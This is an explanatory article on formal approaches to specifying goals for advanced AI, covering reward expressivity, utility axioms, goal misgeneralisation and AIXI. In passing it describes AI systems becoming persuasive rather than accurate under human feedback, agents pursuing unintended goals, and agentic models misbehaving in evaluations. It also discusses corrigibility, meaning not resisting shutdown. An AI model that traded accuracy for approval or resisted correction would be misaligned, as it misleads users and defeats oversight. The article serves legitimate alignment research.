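# Formal approaches to specifying goals for advanced AI systems

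## What it means to specify a goal formally

A formal specification states a goal in mathematics or code, precisely enough that whether an outcome satisfies the goal does not depend on interpretation. Some AI researchers try to write such specifications for very capable future systems, and to prove what a system with a given goal would do. They mostly study simplified mathematical agents, often with unlimited computing power, because they can prove results about them. Many also think this understanding should come before anyone builds machines that outthink humans. Practitioners who work with trained neural networks often doubt that the results apply to those networks.

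In everyday machine learning, "specification" has a looser sense. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses it to mean conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. This is easy for some tasks, such as picking the CAPTCHA tiles that contain a traffic light. For many others, designers struggle to express their intentions in precise mathematical language.

### Making diamond

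Researchers chose "make as much diamond as possible" as a test problem because it seems comparatively easy to define. Diamond has a known atomic structure, while people disagree about what a flourishing life is. *Diamond maximizer* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The score of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, so a diamond that lasts two years scores twice as much as one that lasts a year. The article classes writing the program as an open and extremely hard problem, even if the designer can assume an unphysically large computer.

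Specifying a goal formally is hard partly because a designer has to choose more than a scoring rule. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) separates three choices: what counts as a possible world, how to score the agent in each world, and how much probability each world gets.

An invented example shows that each choice matters. An agent has ten years and two options. It can run a press that is certain to make 150 grams of diamond on the first day, or it can dig for a buried seam that may not exist. If the seam exists, the agent will hold 1,000 grams from the end of the fifth year onward; otherwise it gets nothing.

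| What the designer fixes | Digging | Pressing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seam has probability 0.2; score is grams held after ten years | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 150 | Dig |
| Seam has probability 0.1; same score | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 150 | Press |
| Seam has probability 0.2; score is grams times years of existence | 0.2 × 1,000 × 5 = 1,000 | 150 × 10 = 1,500 | Press |
| No possible world contains a seam; score is grams held after ten years | 0 | 150 | Press |

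The last row differs from the second in a way the numbers don't show. An agent that gives the seam a low probability can raise that probability when it finds traces of carbon, but an agent whose set of possible worlds contains no seam cannot, because evidence only moves probability among the worlds already in the set.

Soares gives an example with all three blanks filled in, a problem posed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964 in which an agent predicts a stream of bits. The possible worlds are all the computer programs that could produce the stream. A program that takes *n* bits to write down gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations. At each step the agent scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared, which is about −0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and −0.69 if it was 0.5. This is a complete formal goal, but the goal is only to predict. The designer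 of the diamond-maker must also say where the carbon atoms are inside an arbitrary program that models the world, a problem called ontology identification.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The standard vocabulary is small. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. A history is the record of what has happened between the two. A policy is a rule that gives, for every history so far, the probability of each next action. A utility function *U* assigns a number to each complete history, higher for better. The expected utility of a policy π is then the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each history *h* is when the agent follows π:

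$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

The table above compares two policies in this way.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, usually works with a more specialised model. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Nothing earlier matters. Benjamin Van Roy (2025), in *Specification*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, adds the goal separately. A reward function gives a number at each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards the further off they are. The agent is to maximise the expected value of

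$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Take a diamond press that is either working or broken. While it works, the agent chooses a speed each day. Slow running makes 1 gram and carries no risk. Fast running makes 2 grams and leaves the press broken the next day with probability one half. A broken press stays broken and makes nothing. With one unit of reward per gram, always running slow is worth

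$$V_{\text{slow}} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Always running fast brings 2 now, plus a one-half chance of facing the same situation tomorrow:

$$V_{\text{fast}} = 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma V_{\text{fast}}, \quad\text{so}\quad V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

At γ = 0.9, the slow policy is worth 10 and the fast one about 3.6. At γ = 0.5, the fast policy is worth more, at about 2.7 compared with 2 for the slow one. Both are worth 3 at γ = 2/3.

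Other policies are possible, such as running fast for one day and slow afterward. In *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Roy (2024) proves that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state it can reach, it picks an action with the highest sum of immediate expected reward and discounted value of the best continuation. At γ = 0.9, a slow day gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a fast day gives 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. A single fast day therefore lowers the expected discounted reward from that day on by 3.5, and no mix of fast and slow days does better than always running slow.

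Changing only γ, with the same reward function, switched the best behaviour from preserving the press to wrecking it. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, even though it can look like a technical setting.

The Markov assumption also requires the designer to include everything relevant in the state. If wear builds up from fast days, "working" is too coarse a description, and the state must record the wear. Van Roy points out that the designer can always use the whole history as the state. This turns any environment into a Markov decision process, but the state then grows at every step. A discounted sum of rewards is one kind of utility function over histories, though this does not settle whether every goal can be expressed as such a sum.

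### Intended, specified and learned goals

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues whatever goal its designer wrote down. Real projects can involve up to three different goals. The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. The specified goal is what they wrote, such as a reward function. The learned goal is what a trained system actually pursues, which observers have to infer from its behavior.

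Intended and specified goals match in some narrow domains. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else captures all the player's preferences. Protecting the queen matters only as far as it helps the player win. Van Roy illustrates a mismatch with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and daughter turned to gold as a result.

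In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot make it stop. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) treats the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, where the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. This score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. A less obvious fault is that it gives the broom no reason to stop, even though filling a cauldron sounds like a modest goal with a natural end. Because the broom maximises its expected score, even a small increase in the probability that the cauldron is full is worth pursuing. If the broom assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full, another bucket may still raise that figure slightly, and nothing in the score counts against fetching it.

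Trained systems show the same gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human evaluators gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems became more persuasive but no more accurate. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the designers wanted correct answers but rewarded approval.

An agent can learn a different goal from the one specified, even when the specification is perfect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it if and only if it collected a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and rewriting the reward function would not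 have fixed it, because the function already rewarded the intended goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises the problem. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one training level out of a hundred, an agent that always runs to the end and misses that coin still earns 99% of the available reward on average. Training that only approximately maximises the average may therefore not correct the habit. In that one level, however, the agent's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is total, so a method that minimises the worst expected regret has to account for it. The paper proves that misgeneralisation is possible under approximate maximisation of expected value but not under the minimax regret objective, so the choice of training objective matters as well as the choice of reward. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were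 more robust than standard training on randomised levels, though they did not always find the minimax policy.

Soares gives human evolution as a larger example. Natural selection optimised brains for genetic fitness alone, but people ended up valuing love, good food and beauty, which correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment. Birth control now lets people pursue some of what they value without passing on their genes. The analogy is suggestive, but natural selection had no designer who could inspect the brain midway and change the procedure.

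Either failure can make the learned goal differ from the intended one, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both can occur in the same system. The two goals can also match by luck. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to get the coin but mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the end of the level. If the coin was always at the end during training, the agent would have received the same rewards as under the correct specification, and it might have learned to pursue the coin. A correct specification is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the learned goal to match the intended one, though it would be unwise to rely on such luck.

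### The three questions of the 2014 agenda

Much of the formal work goes back to a technical report (number 2014-8) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put three questions:

1. How can people create an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given?
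2. How can they formally specify beneficial goals?
3. How can they ensure that the agent will cooperate with its programmers as they improve its design, given that early systems will contain mistakes?

"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" gives the most space to the question of how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, on the grounds that this question leads to the most problems researchers could start on immediately. It lists four topics under highly reliable agent design. The first is how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself. The second is decision theory, which studies which available action counts as best. The third is logical uncertainty, which can arise when a reasoner knows exactly how a machine works but not what it will do, because the computation is too long. The fourth is how an agent can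 have grounds to trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot work out in advance.

On the second question, Soares and Fallenstein looked for agents that reliably learn what to value, rather than expecting anyone to write out human values by hand. The third question leads to corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for it.

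The questions correspond fairly well to the three goals. The first is whether the system pursues what its designers specified, the second is about the gap between what they intended and what they specified, and the third is what protection remains when nobody has noticed a gap. Diamond was chosen to isolate the first question, because failure with such a simple goal can't be blamed on the complexity of human values. Soares and Fallenstein were thinking of a system whose architecture people design and understand, and argued that in safety-critical work some of the theory has to come first. For a system that emerges from training, the first question becomes whether the learned goal matches the specified one, and it is much less clear that the same mathematics answers it.

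### Who does this work

MIRI dominated the early years of this research. By its own account, it concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and in 2020 its leaders became pessimistic that its existing research would produce results in time. It now focuses on public communication and governance, and calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

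Academic researchers study much of this subject, often using reinforcement learning theory. Van Roy's 2024 notes are from Stanford's course *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, which emphasises formalising ideas. At MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell studies games in which a machine has to learn what a person wants. Vanessa Kosoy, formerly a research associate at MIRI, works on provable guarantees for safe agents at the research organisation CORAL.

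Newer organisations include LawZero, a nonprofit that the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai founded another, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). Their model is cryptography, where people broke and patched ciphers for centuries until researchers defined security precisely and built schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that July, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. So far, RESI and Tsimerman's institute have more plans than results.

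The field also has its own journal, the Alignment Journal, whose senior editors include Hadfield-Menell, Kosoy and Van Roy. It seeks papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were removed, and it invites impossibility theorems and failed formalisations. One of the first papers it listed as under review is about how accurate a proxy for human values must be for an agent to optimise hard for it without catastrophe.

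## Which goals a reward or utility function can express

The diamond press's goal was easy to write as a sum of rewards, with one unit per gram. Many goals don't have that form. Whether an agent keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier, and a judge who wants to be just and merciful may have no single scale for measuring both. An old theorem from economics gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent a goal, and a newer one from reinforcement learning does the same for rewards collected step by step.

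### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent preferences over gambles if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a guaranteed outcome is a gamble that gives that outcome probability 1.

| Axiom | What it demands | A goal that breaks it |
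|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other | "Be just and merciful", with no ranking when the two conflict |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | "Do what the majority prefers", when majorities favour A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third gamble C never changes which is better | "Make diamond, but keep expected dust within a limit" |
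| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B | "Never risk an injury, and then make diamond" |

The dust limit breaks independence. Suppose expected dust must not exceed 1 unit. Plan X makes 10 grams of diamond and 2 units of dust, while plan Y makes 5 grams and no dust. Y is better because X exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the press stays off. X then has an expected output of 5 grams of diamond and 1 unit of dust, which is allowed, while Y has an expected output of only 2.5 grams. X is now better, even though the coin flip affected both plans equally.

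The injury rule violates continuity because it gives safety absolute priority. A gamble that yields either an extra gram of diamond or an injury is worse than doing nothing if the probability of injury is above zero, and better if it is zero. No probability of injury therefore makes the gamble exactly as good as doing nothing.

The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* ranks gambles the same way by its expected value. With a finite list of outcomes, the main idea of the proof is short. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, every other outcome *x* is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and *u*(*x*) is the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence allows us to swap each outcome in a larger gamble for its equivalent. A gamble that gives outcome *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ* then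 reduces to a single chance of the best outcome:

$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so ranking gambles by preference gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

Multiplying *u* by a positive constant, or adding a constant, leaves the ranking unchanged, so a utility of 7 means nothing by itself. The numbers matter because they determine which risks are worth taking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car for which a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The break-even crash rate is one in six. A designer who would accept at most one crash in a million trips would have to set the crash at about −10 million, and few people would guess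 that number.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning usually requires more than a utility function, because the goal must be expressed as a sum of rewards, each a single number, that the agent receives over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected value of such a sum.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four axioms already guarantee that some reward function adds up to the history's utility. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step caused. But a limited agent may be unable to remember the history or compute such a reward. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action.

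Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can convey. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. They considered three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable
- a partial ordering of policies, in which she might rate some as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid
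- a partial ordering of trajectories, such as a preference for reaching the goal safely within a time limit, or else a nearer subgoal within a shorter one

For each of the three, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

For example, suppose a patrol robot alternates between two corridors, keeping to the left or right in each. Either side is fine as long as it is the same in both, so the acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. An optimal policy picks a best action in every state it reaches, and the robot reaches both corridors. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, left and right must therefore both be best actions in each corridor. Left-right and right-left then also pick a best action everywhere, so the same reward makes these unacceptable policies optimal too.

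Alice could settle for less, and ask only that each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one. This doesn't help here. The robot's choice of side never affects where it goes next, so its total reward is one amount for its side in the first corridor plus another for its side in the second. It follows that

$$V(\text{left-left}) + V(\text{right-right}) = V(\text{left-right}) + V(\text{right-left})$$

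and both terms on the left can't exceed both terms on the right.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides, for any finite environment and any task of these kinds, whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first computes the expected number of times each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of this number multiplied by the state's unknown reward. Requiring two policies to be equally good therefore gives a linear equation in the rewards, and requiring one to be better than another gives a linear inequality. The algorithm only has to compare acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. A linear program looks for the rewards that separate the two groups by the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards; otherwise, it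 reports that none exist. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks can therefore arise without being contrived, although a random set of policies doesn't much resemble a goal anyone has. More worrying for a designer, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know exactly where Bob will operate.

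*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a preference over gambles on histories, so two policies that always lead to the same histories are equally good. This definition excludes one kind of task that Abel and colleagues had found inexpressible, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

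To the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms they add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Write *t·A* for the gamble *A* with one step of experience, *t*, placed in front of it. The axiom says that putting the same step in front of two gambles multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(*t*), from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. In terms of utilities:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

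Now let *B* be the empty history, with utility 0, and let *r*(*t*) be the utility of the step *t* alone. The equation becomes

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

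The patrol robot's goal breaks the fifth axiom. After a step on the left, another step on the left is better than one on the right, but after a step on the right, the preference reverses. The axiom rules this out because γ(*t*) is never negative, so placing a step in front can shrink or erase a preference but not reverse it.

### Richer languages for goals

Giving the robot a memory is a simple fix. If the state records which side the robot used last, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses that side again, and this reward is Markov in the enlarged state.

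A reward machine does this systematically. It is a small automaton that changes its internal state as events occur, and the reward depends on that state. The robot's machine needs three states: no side chosen yet, left, and right. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains that pairing each state of the environment with each state of the machine gives a Markov decision process that standard algorithms can handle.

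Designers can also write the goal as a logical formula and let software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. It can express "keep returning to the charger, and never enter the stairwell", as well as conditional or periodic sequences of tasks. Designers then choose rewards on the combined process so that maximising them also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reports that earlier methods that guaranteed optimality were impractical because they needed too much data and gave no clear way to choose key settings.

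Discounting causes part of the problem. A formula about endless behavior gives the distant future full weight, while a discounted sum gives it almost none. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 gives the future more weight but makes learning slow and unstable. Kazemi and colleagues maximize average reward per step instead. Their guarantee covers goals that no finite stretch of behavior can violate, such as "keep returning to the charger". It excludes goals like "never enter the stairwell", which a single step can permanently violate, and many safety requirements have that form.

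Some goals cannot be expressed by a reward function even with memory. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training on a hard problem seldom finds the best policy. They study three families of tasks.

In a multi-objective task, several rewards matter at once. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the task is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a farm robot can water either of two fields for a yield of 4 from that field and nothing from the other, or split the water for a yield of 2 from each. If the goal is to maximise the lower of the two yields, splitting is best. But under any weighted sum, the value of splitting is the average of the values of the other two options, so it can never be the single best option. By the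 same theorem, a single Markov reward cannot express strict priorities or minimum thresholds, except in degenerate cases.

Another family is risk-sensitive tasks. A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utility function such as the square root of the total can represent this preference, since √5 is about 2.2 and the gamble's expected utility is half of √11, or about 1.7. But Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward adds up to such a transformed total. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward does not depend on. Here memory does help, if the state records the running total and the time.

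Skalse and Abate call the remaining family modal tasks, because they concern what is possible. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep the option of returning, but not to use it. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. No single reward function does this for every environment. Linear temporal logic can't express the task either, because it also describes only what actually happens. "People must always be able to switch the machine off" seems to be a requirement of this kind.

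These results limit what one reward function can express, but agents can still learn many of the tasks. Researchers already have specialised algorithms for some tasks in each family. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares, pair by pair, seventeen formalisms that researchers could use to specify objectives.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, September 2026) proposes a way to organise such comparisons. It borrows the distinction in linguistics between a sentence's form and its meaning. A reward function is the form, and the preference over policies that it produces is the meaning. Two different reward functions can therefore have the same meaning. For example, a runner training for a marathon might add a small reward for each day's improvement. This leaves the best plan unchanged only if getting slower carries a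 matching penalty. Otherwise the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again, collecting the bonus each time.

On this view, designers choose a language partly for what it can express and partly for how easily an agent can compute with it. Markov rewards are popular largely because they are easy to compute with. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy. They also overstate the 2021 theorem when they restate it informally, claiming that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. This is false for an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can express any such set.

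### Whether human values fit the axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. Completeness is probably the hardest to defend for human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two options.

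That is different from finding them equally good, because then a small bonus, such as free shipping for the furniture, would decide the choice. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that their preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences.

The standard defence of completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose it prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. It starts with A+ and accepts a swap for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It then accepts a swap of B for A for the same reason, and ends up with something worse than it started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has given the fullest version of this "money pump" argument.

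Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, replies that the agent only needs one extra rule, which is never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B then keeps B when offered A. Sami Petersen has formalised the rule and shown that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The disagreement is over whether a rational choice may depend on past options. Gustafsson assumes that only what lies ahead matters, whereas an agent that follows the rule must remember what it has turned down. That requirement seems modest, and it is hard to see why every capable system would reject it.

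Completeness is only part of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. They identify four claims behind most alignment work:

1. People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

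Critics of the claim about behavior point to well-documented biases and to the difficulty of inferring preferences from choices. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may have a bizarre utility function that values exactly that sequence of purchases. Critics also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health. A ranking omits those reasons, so it gives little guidance about new options. Bowling and colleagues partly answer these objections by distinguishing a goal from the behavior of someone pursuing it. A person who chooses badly may still have a goal that fits the axioms. This distinction addresses the biases, but not gaps in the goal itself.

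Besides the reply about money pumps, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make two points against expected utility as a standard of rationality. For a large class of utility functions, no practical computation yields choices that obey the axioms, so an agent with limited resources may do better to ignore them. The standard also predicts little, because even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. A defender can answer that the standard does yield predictions if one restricts the utility functions under consideration, and they accept this. But the predictions then depend largely on the restriction, which needs its own justification.

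One objection to simply satisfying a person's preferences is that preferences change. If the person has only learned new facts, a system could aim at what they would want if fully informed. But people also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. A system that maximises the satisfaction of current preferences may also shift them in undesirable ways. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that the standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

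Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combining many people's preferences is computationally intractable, lets people gain by misreporting what they want, and hides real disputes about values. They would instead have the people affected agree on norms for each role an AI system plays, such as that of a good assistant.

They accept that a reward function that outputs a single number can work well for tasks like buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. Many of their alternatives are also mathematical, including utilities with several components, partial orderings and logics of duty. Their argument is therefore strong against a single utility function for everything a person values, but much weaker against formal specification in general. Role norms don't remove the difficulty, since someone still has to say what a good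 assistant does when helpfulness and honesty conflict.

### Whether any fixed specification is enough

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader objection, which covers reward functions, learned models of preferences and written constitutions alike. The paper, first posted in December 2025, argues from four premises:

1. Facts about what people choose do not settle what anyone ought to choose.
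2. Values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure.
3. A capable system changes the world, so a fixed statement of values will stop fitting it.
4. The known ways around each of these problems depend on conditions that the other problems rule out.

Spizzirri concludes that a fixed specification alone is insufficient for alignment that stays robust as systems become more capable and autonomous.

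The premise about facts and values comes from David Hume. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the data look the same in each case. Designers could supply a value judgment themselves, for instance by assuming that people have a utility function and using data only to estimate it. Spizzirri objects that this leaves the gap between facts and values in place, because the assumption is itself a value judgment. That is true, but every agent, human or artificial, starts from some commitment that it didn't derive from facts. The premise shows that data alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that every stated commitment must be wrong. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, might hope that data could track those facts. Spizzirri answers that realists disagree about what the facts are, and that designers couldn't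 tell when they had found them.

The premise about plural values comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. One reply is to specify how to resolve conflicts between values, but Spizzirri notes that people also disagree about how to do this. Another is to use a partial ordering, which leaves some options unranked. Spizzirri accepts that this can represent plural values, but says the system must eventually act, and will then have to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. An arbitrary choice may be less damaging than this suggests, because when neither of two options is better, taking either can be permissible. Spizzirri also concedes that a system with revisable values would face the same problem whenever it acts, so plural values do not by themselves count against using a fixed specification.

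The premise about a changing world seems the strongest. Suppose designers define consent as explicit approval. Years later, an assistant has built such rapport with its users that they approve things they would once have refused. Explicit approval no longer shows that a choice was unmanipulated, and the old definition doesn't specify which of the two mattered. None of the goal languages above can handle this, because each takes the meaning of its basic terms as given.

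One remedy is to keep updating the specification. Spizzirri considers this the right direction but argues that retraining only replaces one snapshot with a newer one, and that the system optimises a fixed target in between. Designers could also define the goal indirectly, as what people would decide on reflection. Spizzirri objects to constructivists, who hold that a rational procedure generates moral truths, that someone has to specify the procedure and that its advocates disagree about what it should be. The same objection would apply to defining the goal indirectly.

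The premise that the workarounds undermine one another is less secure. Spizzirri says it covers only known approaches and does not prove that every fixed specification must fail. The paper cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), in which AI models acting as agents misbehaved far more often than ordinary evaluations had suggested. That result fits the theory, but the experiment had no system with revisable values for comparison, so it can't show that fixed specifications caused the misbehavior.

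Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside monitoring, but recommends an "open" specification for autonomous systems, in which the system revises both its goals and the concepts behind them through continuing interaction with people. Goals revised this way could drift, or someone could manipulate them, so people would have to monitor the revisions and decide which ones count as improvements. Spizzirri admits that the rules for that monitoring are themselves a specification and could also become fixed.

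## Idealised agents and what they leave out

A designer who has written down a goal still needs to know what pursuing it well would mean for an agent. Theorists usually answer this for an agent with unlimited computing power. The best-known answer is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a fairly complete account of an agent that studies an unfamiliar world from outside and collects rewards. There is much less theory about an agent that is part of the world and can rewrite its own program.

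### Why theorists drop the limit on computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax. He argued in part that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from another. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess by tracing every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and then working backward, assuming that each player always picks their best move. No computer can search that whole tree of moves, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. But a faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he lacked the idea of searching a tree.

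Soares, in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), separates problems that people could solve with a big enough computer from problems that they still couldn't. Answering questions about pictures was the first kind of problem long before it was practical. Imagine an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A computer the size of Jupiter could try every hypothesis about the box up to some length, discard those that don't fit the evidence, and give the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score well. Nobody can write the equivalent program for making diamond. Nothing outside the program would score its results, so it would have to find the carbon atoms inside each hypothesis. Soares concludes that solving this problem takes an idea nobody has yet, and that people can look for it now without knowing how future machines will work.

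Some solutions are unacceptable even for an agent with unlimited computing power. An agent could check a planned successor by simulating everything the successor would ever do, but it would then have to be larger than the successor, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter one. Theorists rule out such tricks by adding requirements.

Several people who commented on Soares's post worried that the hard part might lie in the limits on computing power. One argued that assuming unlimited computing power directs attention to the wrong problems. AIXI can use a single, maximally detailed model of the world, so it seems puzzling how the concept "carbon atom" could survive a change in that model's physics. A limited system always keeps several models, some coarse and some fine, because coarse ones take less computation, and the practical question is how to keep them linked. Another, Jacob Cannell,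 gave the example of simulating an infinite universe. A good method does the same amount of work whatever the size of the universe, as in some video games, but someone who starts by assuming lots of computing power may never look for such a method.

Soares replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others later replaced a whole class of those rules with a principled method, probabilistic graphical models, so the systems' builders would have been wrong to say that a messy world allows only rules of thumb. Cannell answered that graphical models took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced most hand-built systems. Cannell seems right about the history. Soares's test is still useful, because failing to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power suggests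 a missing idea. We learn much less from a success, because the solution may rely on computing power that a real system lacks.

### Building AIXI

AIXI starts from Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose there are only two candidate programs. One is 10 bits long and tosses a fair coin for each bit of output. The other is 16 bits long and repeats 0110 forever. The starting odds are 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻¹⁶, or 64 to 1 in favour of the coin-tossing program.

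The repeating program gives each bit of its pattern probability 1, while the coin gives it probability ½. Each bit that fits the pattern therefore doubles the odds in the pattern's favour. After six such bits the odds are even, and after ten they are 16 to 1 for the pattern. The predicted probability that the next bit also fits is then

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{17}\times\tfrac12\approx 0.97.$$

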